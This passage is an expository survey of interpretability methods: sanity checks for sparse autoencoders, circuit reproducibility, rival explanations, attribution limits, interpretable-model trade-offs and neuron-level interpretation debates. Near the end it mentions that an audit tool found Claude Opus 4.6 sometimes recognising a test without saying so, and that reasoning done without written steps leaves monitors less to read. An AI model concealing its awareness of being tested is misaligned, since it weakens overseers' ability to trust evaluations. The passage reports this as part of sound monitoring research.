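An encoder sets the amounts z, most of them to zero, and a decoder holds the directions d. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained autoencoders with versions in which they had frozen one half at random values. In a third version, each direction could move only slightly from its random start. These are the results for one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B:

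| | Fully trained | Directions nearly fixed | Directions random | Encoder random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept with one unit (chance is 0.50) | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

They also had a language model describe 200 units and tested how well the descriptions predicted when each unit was active. The score was 0.90 for trained autoencoders and 0.88 for those with nearly fixed directions.

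Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders, because they pick whichever baseline did best on each measure. Across all the layers and models they tested, the trained versions did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detecting concepts and 20 of 30 on editing. The "nearly fixed" directions can also move substantially during training. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was originally at right angles to it, so training could have added a good deal of information to these directions. But when they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with such a feature, the editing score was still 0.68.

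An editing score of 0.72 is poor evidence by itself that the directions mean anything. An engineer should report how far the result exceeds the control. Drori's nonsense-task circuit came from the same kind of check on a pruning method.

### Repeating the analysis

When repeated analyses disagree, the meaning depends on whether they used the same network or a retrained one. *Signal or noise?* examines networks that classify heart recordings. Maps from networks that differed only in their random seeds had an average correlation of 0.52, even though all the networks performed well. The method may be unreliable, or the networks may have learned to do the same task with different parts.

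If the network stays the same and only the settings change, any disagreement comes from the method. Sheng and Fu, for example, listed the ten highest-scoring attention heads in an ordinary model and in one with 75% of its weights at zero, then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists that share eight heads score 8/12, or 0.67. The average score was 0.666, which suggests that the models share a mechanism.

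But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random in the same models, the overlap fell to 0.028. In a separate analysis without ties, the overlap was 0.006, close to the value for lists drawn at random from the 1,024 heads.

High agreement also has to be compared with a baseline. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits twice from the same model and compared groups of connections, the overlap was 0.78 to 0.80, compared with 0.75 to 0.77 for random selections of the same size. The two runs ranked the groups more similarly than chance, but the overlap figure alone would have greatly exaggerated their agreement. Conclusions about size held up better, but not under every setting. Of three training regimes, the same ones led to larger circuits whether the analysis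 treated an attention head's queries and keys as one part or two. For one type of circuit, however, the result depended on how much loss the pruning allowed. Circuits of the same size can also consist of different parts.

Repetition can also improve a circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition for circuit-finding methods, it helped to combine several methods and filter out components whose contributions were unstable.

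### Looking for rivals

An explanation can pass all these tests while a different one passes them equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this with networks small enough to try every possible circuit. Their main example computes "exclusive or", the valve monitor's task, which more than one algorithm can do:

| Sensors | At least one open | Both open | Flag: the first but not the second | Only sensor 1 open | Only sensor 2 open | Flag: either |
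|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| 0, 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 0 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The network had two middle layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each did the whole task perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", and found an average of about 536 per circuit that fitted the activations.

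They also started from two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for units that behaved like the algorithms' steps. They found 159 placements with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm, so even a perfect score on the first test couldn't show which algorithm the network used.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the middle layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on up to four logic functions at once reduced the number. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

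These counts probably overstate the problem. Adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit, so many of the 85 may be near-duplicates. Two sensors also provide only four cases (plus a little noise) for telling explanations apart, whereas a pedestrian detector can receive an endless variety of pictures. The more serious finding is that different algorithms passed the same intervention test in one network. Nobody has shown that this stops happening in large networks, where an exhaustive search is impossible.

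An engineer can still name the most likely rivals and choose tests on which they disagree. For the "legs" unit, the obvious one is that it responds to zebra crossings:

| Picture | If it detects legs | If it detects stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Person on a crossing | High | High |
| Person on a plain road | High | Low |
| Empty crossing | Low | High |

Thousands of pictures like the first would not help to decide between the two, but a few dozen of the others would.

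### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

The bracket circuit passed the hardest of the six tests by correctly predicting that the full model would fail on long nested lists. Explanations that give each input one score often can't make such predictions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a strong version of this.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output for the example minus the model's average output over a baseline set of reference examples. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

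Suppose an engineer has such scores for one applicant and wants to know how the output behaves when one input moves by up to δ from its present value. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously over a range wider than δ on each side, and the baseline gives some weight to values inside that range but more than δ away.
- The set of possible models is rich enough. It has to include every model that shows the behaviour in question within δ and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition for behaviour that is itself made of linear pieces.

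Take any two behaviours, such as "rises" and "falls", and any rule for choosing between them from the scores alone. Let a be the rule's chance of recognising the first behaviour, for the model on which it does worst, and b the same for the second. Then

a + b ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, so in the worst case no rule based on the scores beats it.

Here is the idea with a single input, a present value of 3 and a baseline of 0:

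| | Output at 0 | At 2 | At 3 | At 4 | Score at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Model B | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Completeness requires both scores to be 3 − 0 = 3. The engineer therefore can't tell from the score which model they have, even though raising the input raises model A's output and lowers model B's.

The worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. On almost all of them, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing when used to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and also when used to judge whether the input mattered. Simpler methods such as plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

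The theorem doesn't rule out explanations that contain more than a score. In an additive model, the plotted curve for debts shows whether a little more debt raises the risk, which the single contribution of 0.8 doesn't show. Plain gradients are reliable for small enough changes. An engineer can also skip the explanation and run the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether ten inputs matter, if the model's output changes no faster than its inputs. This test never raises a false alarm and detects more than 90% of real effects. For a requirement such as "age must play no role", it is better than any list of scores.

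### Networks with known answers

Nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary network, so researchers also test their methods on networks built with a known circuit. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. One program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the text "xacx", a feedforward layer marks the tokens 1, 0, 0, 1, and an attention head averages the marks to give 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. The sparse Python model estimated nesting depth with much the same averaging, but it learned to do so in training.

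Compiled networks are unrealistically tidy because the compiler gives every variable its own space in the residual stream and leaves most weights at zero. InterpBench therefore trains small transformers to follow known circuits. Of its 86 transformers, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers found in GPT-2. Training penalises wrong answers, wrong responses to swaps inside the intended circuit, and any response to swaps outside it. The resulting weights look much like those of an ordinary trained network, but the circuit is known.

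An earlier comparison on hand-made circuits couldn't show whether ACDC, which tests connections by removing them, was better than a method that learns a mask over nodes. On 16 InterpBench models, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). A simple gradient method did badly, but this may be peculiar to the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues had trained the models until they followed the circuits perfectly, which left very small gradients.

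The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) comes closer to real models, using four tasks and five language models. One track scores circuits by how faithful they are at a range of sizes. The other tests how well methods find where a model represents a variable that matters to the task. A method that learns from examples of that variable did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons.

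Success on tests with known answers carries over only weakly to real models. Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. One type of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the directions when all were equally common, but 43% when some were rare, as in real models. With rare directions, the other three types recovered only 7% to 9%, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation. On Gemma-2-2B, versions of the best-performing type with frozen random parts again came close to the trained one. Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a worst-case test, since a method that can't find a circuit in a tiny model with one task is unlikely to find one in a large model with thousands. These benchmarks are best used to reject methods. If a method passes, an engineer still has to run the other tests on the network at hand.

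### Can several explanations be true?

Philosophers of science have long accepted that one event can have several correct explanations at different levels of detail. For the textbook valve network, "it flags disagreement", "it subtracts twice h₂ from the number of open sensors" and "u₂ is −2" are all true. A record can contain all three, and the last two help explain why the first is true.

Méloux and colleagues anticipated this reply and looked for explanations that conflict even when the question and the level of detail are fixed. "At least one, unless both" and "only sensor 1 or only sensor 2" are both algorithms, but they have different intermediate steps.

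A more practical reply is that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which critics warned that one method's interventions might activate pathways that are dormant in ordinary runs. Its defenders answered, among other things, that the explanations still allowed people to predict and change what the model did. Similarly, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same motions.

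This is a good answer when the rival accounts make the same predictions for everything the requirement covers. If two accounts of the valve network predict the same flag for every reading and every fault the designers care about, the choice between them doesn't matter. The choice between "legs" and "stripes" matters a lot, because they lead to the same predictions on the training pictures but different ones for a person on a plain road. The record should list the remaining rivals and the cases where their predictions would differ.

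### A record for one trace

Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers studying circuits report what they extracted, the rules and thresholds they used, how they broke ties, and their random baselines and negative controls. The record below applies this to the "legs" unit of a pedestrian detector whose concept layer has a side channel. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended role | Respond to visible human legs, and make "pedestrian" more likely when it does (written before testing) |
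| Component | Unit "legs" in the concept layer; weights from design 4, data version 8, seed 1 |
| Intervention | Paint out the legs in 400 daytime pictures of people on plain roads and fill in the background |
| Predicted effect | "Legs" score falls by 0.6; other concept scores stay the same; logit for "pedestrian" falls by 1.2 |
| Observed effect | "Legs" score falls by 0.6; "upright posture" score falls by 0.4; logit falls by 1.8 |
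| Realism check | Concept scores, alone and in pairs, stay within the range for ordinary pictures |
| Control result | Painting out an equal area of road lowers the logit by 0.1; in an untrained network, painting out the legs changes the "legs" score by 0.01 |
| Repeats | A second painting tool gives a logit fall of 1.7; of four retrained networks, three agree and one shows almost no change in "legs" |
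| Rival tested | Stripes: the score on empty crossings should be above 0.6 if the rival is right; it is 0.1 |
| New inputs | Roundabouts at night: predicted score above 0.6 in 90% of pictures with visible legs; observed in 58% |
| Coverage | "Legs" 25% of the logit, other named concepts 45%, side channel 30% (unexplained) |
| Verdict | Supported by day for these weights, with the posture effect unresolved; not supported at roundabouts at night |

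The label head gives "legs" a weight of 2.0, so the fall of 0.6 in that unit accounts for 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2 of the fall in the logit, as predicted. The other 0.6 comes from "upright posture", which has a weight of 1.5 and fell by 0.4. A person whose legs are missing may look less upright, or information about legs may have leaked into the posture unit, which a leakage test could detect. The failure at night is less surprising, because the carmaker's trace table listed only 12 training pictures of roundabouts at night.

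## Choosing between a transparent design and inspecting an ordinary network

The tests for the "legs" unit would work equally well on a unit that an engineer found in a finished network. A developer can therefore build a network with readable parts, or train an ordinary one and inspect it afterwards.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should use interpretable models for decisions that can seriously harm people, such as refusing bail. A post hoc explanation that matched an opaque model on every input could replace the model. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and its users can't tell which.

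An explanation can also match a model's outputs but be wrong about how the model produces them. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, and both correlate with race in the data. A second model could reproduce most of those predictions from race alone. Anyone who treated the second model as an explanation of the first would wrongly conclude that the first used race.

One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get each one wrong 1% of the time, about 73% of forms contain a mistake. A program called CORELS found three rules that do about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than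 three. CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest value of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, a rule must correct at least 1% of the predictions to be included. Anyone can read the resulting rules and object, for instance, that they treat young men and young women differently.

COMPAS is a weak example of an opaque model, though. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that keeping the model secret didn't make it more accurate, but it provides little evidence about what a complicated network could achieve.

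### Many good models

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give better evidence in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. They compared seven kinds of model on FICO's loan-default data. An eight-layer neural network was right 72.2% of the time, and a decision tree with only seven endpoints also reached about 72%. For four of the models, they then scrambled one input at a time and measured how much each model's loss rose.

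| Model | Accuracy | Rise in loss: outside risk estimate | Rise in loss: recent credit inquiries | Rise in loss: share of credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The models are about equally accurate, but they depend on different inputs. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the **Rashomon effect**, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a murder. The Rashomon set is the set of models that perform nearly as well as the best one.

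Rudin and colleagues argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains simple models. Suppose every complicated model has a simple one within distance δ, meaning the two behave almost identically. If the Rashomon set has room for 50 separate balls of radius δ, each contains a simple model, so at least 50 of the good models are simple. The argument relies heavily on the first assumption, which is reasonable for decision trees because small trees can approximate larger ones, but nobody has shown that every good image classifier has a simple neighbour.

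Noise also helps. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on illnesses and job losses that no input records. A very flexible model fits this noise in the training data and then does worse on new cases, so analysts have to choose a simpler kind of model anyway. But if a complicated rule determines every label exactly, the Rashomon set can be tiny.

A large Rashomon set is useful for tracing intent because designers can search it for a model that meets their requirements. The program TreeFARMS lists all the near-best small decision trees for a dataset, and found 1,365 for a set of COMPAS records. The lender from earlier could search such a list for a model in which a longer credit history never raises the predicted risk, then record that requirement as the reason for its choice.

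### Where the evidence supports Rudin

Other comparisons mostly support Rudin on tables with named inputs. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model built from small decision trees, often with a few terms for pairs of inputs. On 24 real datasets in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), EBM had an average AUC of 0.9080, compared with 0.9094 for LightGBM, an opaque model made of many trees.

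*TabArena* (2025) is less favourable to EBM. Its Elo ratings, like those in chess, imply that a tuned LightGBM would beat a tuned EBM about 80% of the time. Elo counts a narrow win the same as a large one, so both results can be right. But TabArena also estimates that the best model's error is 14.4% lower than EBM's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's.

Opaque models have also improved. Foundation models, networks pretrained on many tables, now lead the field, with Kumo-Tabular and TabPFN-3.5 near the top of the latest leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026). A lender should therefore measure the gap on its own data instead of assuming there isn't one. Building the readable model also takes effort. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very sparse models took much longer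 to train.

For images, Rudin recommends prototype networks, but Hoffmann and colleagues later showed that these can match one bird's head to another bird's stomach. Rudin and colleagues allow exceptions where nobody has a practical way to build an interpretable model, which includes most uses of large language models.

### Why ordinary networks looked unreadable

The best argument for inspecting ordinary networks is that the most capable models are ordinary networks. Steerling-8B, which has a concept layer, scored about 11% below comparable models, and training with sparse weights takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Inspection also lets engineers investigate behaviour that nobody considered when choosing the design, such as a model recognising that it is being tested.

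Ordinary networks are hard to inspect because one neuron often responds to things that seem unrelated. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the usual explanation is **superposition**, the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) explains that a network with more independent concepts than neurons can't give each concept a direction at right angles to all the others. It can still use directions that overlap.

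Here two neurons store three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching component of that feature's direction, adds the results and applies ReLU.

| What is in the picture | Neuron A | Neuron B | Reading for "cat" | Reading for "car" | Reading for "tree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
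| Tree | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each feature comes through perfectly when it appears alone, so this arrangement works well for features that rarely occur together. But neuron A takes part in representing all three, so no single label fits it. If large networks work like this, engineers have to separate the features before they can trace anything, usually with a sparse autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues showed that some of the scores for those autoencoders prove little.

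### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, some of which Cammarata had helped to find. The most famous example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect. This makes "V shape" a better label than one that fits only cats and cars.

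Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The final mixture looks arbitrary to anyone who hasn't seen the steps.

| Model | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, in 2023 | 1.7% of neurons interpretable | Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI, by its most generous measure |
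| GPT-2 XL, in 2026 | About 70% have one main meaning | Random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons |
| Qwen3-32B, in 2026 | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood | Preliminary audits that count neuron "poles" |

The second row comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A sample of 500 puts the figure within about four percentage points of the true value, so the main uncertainty is over what counts as one meaning. A pole is one end of a neuron's range, strongly positive or strongly negative. Counting poles separately makes the result more favourable, because a neuron with a different meaning at each end counts as two poles with one meaning each. The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and Cammarata says the percentages depend on where one sets the threshold for weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic,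 for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. He also doubts that engineers can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, because a neuron that detects pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with another neuron. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center was harsher, writing that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

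In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of its experts' neuron activations on each run raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons. From a description alone, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron.

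That last test is easy because the other passages were random text, so a description such as "legs" would pass even if the neuron responded to trousers. In a harder second test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones a model predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a perfect replacement could have repaired. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

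Other researchers have also found neurons more useful than expected. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, needed only about 100 neurons to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron can have the same effect on very different inputs. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both in text about the author of the fourth Gospel and in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time.

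Together, these results are good evidence that engineers should try interpreting the neurons themselves before training a second model to replace them. They don't settle Nanda's main objection, because a list of accurate labels doesn't explain how thousands of neurons combine to produce one decision.

### A role that nobody assigned

An engineer inspecting an ordinary pedestrian detector might find a neuron for legs that passes every test required of the "legs" unit in a concept layer. A neuron for zebra crossings could pass equally strict tests, so the engineer can tell whether a readable neuron reflects intended behaviour only by comparing it with a written requirement.

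If the requirement calls for detecting legs, the company can record that the neuron helps to meet it and that a named person accepted the neuron. This is a design decision, but it only explains why the company kept the neuron. To explain why the neuron exists, the company would need a link to the training data, like the one for u₂ in the valve network.

Findings from inspecting an ordinary network can go out of date sooner, because after retraining, different neurons may do the same job and the engineer has to search for them again. In a network with a concept layer, the "legs" unit stays in the same place after retraining, so the team can rerun the old tests on it.

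Inspection is especially weak evidence that something is absent. A lender that finds no neuron for age can't conclude that age plays no role, because the information may be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

### Turning activations into words

Interpretability teams at two leading AI companies have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had switched from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could solve directly. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team there now favours work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

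Fully explaining a network's mechanisms has proved difficult, while the need to inspect networks in some way has become more urgent. Lindsey points out that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, which leaves reviewers less to read. Translating internal activity into text is proving easier, and Anthropic already uses tools for this in its monitoring, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

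*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced one of these tools, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two copies of the language model. The first describes an activation in words, the second rebuilds the activation from that description, and both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model had sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it, and the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

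The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. If "a nurse asks about a drug dose" lets the second copy rebuild the activation well, the nurse might still be an invented detail that didn't make the reconstruction worse. Even a correct description, like a successful probe, shows only what the activation contains. These descriptions are a good source of hypotheses for a trace, but an engineer has to test them by changing the activation.

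### The case against mechanistic accounts

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that complete mechanistic accounts were never realistic. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and a summary short enough for a person to grasp would leave out the unusual cases in which risks often arise. They also point to a poor record, including a study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that handled one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons and change behaviour by adjusting those patterns.

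Their point about unusual cases applies to Goodfire's results, where a 2.9% rise in average loss could include large errors on rare inputs. The point is less convincing against an account of a single behaviour. The explanation of how a sparse model closes brackets fits in a few sentences, and it correctly predicted unusual failures. Their own approach also needs testing, since suppressing a concept in Steerling-8B had side effects.

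Rudin starts from the same premise, that a short explanation of a complicated model must leave something out, and concludes that developers should choose a simpler model. That is good advice whenever a simpler model can do the job, and Hendrycks and Hiscott's advice applies when it can't.

### Matching the design to the task

Developers can find out which case they are in by training an opaque model first and then trying to match its performance with a readable one, as Rudin and colleagues recommend. Rudin has also suggested a law requiring any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how well interpretable methods performed. Even without such a law, that result belongs in the trace, because it shows how much performance the organisation would have lost by choosing the readable model.

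| Type of task | What must be traced | Option that fits | Cost | Test it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy tables with named inputs, such as credit risk | How each input changes the score | Additive model or short rule list | Analysts' time and often a little accuracy | Compare it with the best opaque model; find records in which correlated inputs differ |
| Few enough inputs to list, such as simplified collision avoidance | The correct output for every input | Any network, plus a lookup table for its mistakes | A reference table and a run on every input | Check that the reference table expresses the intent and that rounding to it is safe |
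| Pictures that experts judge by known signs, such as knee X-rays | Which signs led to the decision | Concept layer | Labels for every sign, and accuracy if the list is incomplete | Test for leakage; use pictures in which the sign and its likely substitutes occur separately |
| General text for which topic-level reasons are enough | How much named topics contributed to a word | Language model with a concept layer | Lower benchmark scores than comparable models | Report the share from named concepts; compare edits with random ones |
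| A narrow rule that must be followed step by step, such as closing brackets | Each step of the computation | Small model with sparse weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation of an ordinary model of similar ability | Predict failures of the complete model on new inputs |
| Open-ended work that needs a leading model | Whether a specified behaviour occurs, and what sets it off | Ordinary network with inspection and monitoring | Specialist staff, and no guarantee of a complete account | Write predictions before each intervention; run controls; test behaviour separately |
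| Any decision in which an input must play no role, such as age in lending | That changing the input leaves the decision unchanged | Leave the input out, whatever the design | Possibly some accuracy | Look for other inputs that reveal it; vary them and compare decisions |
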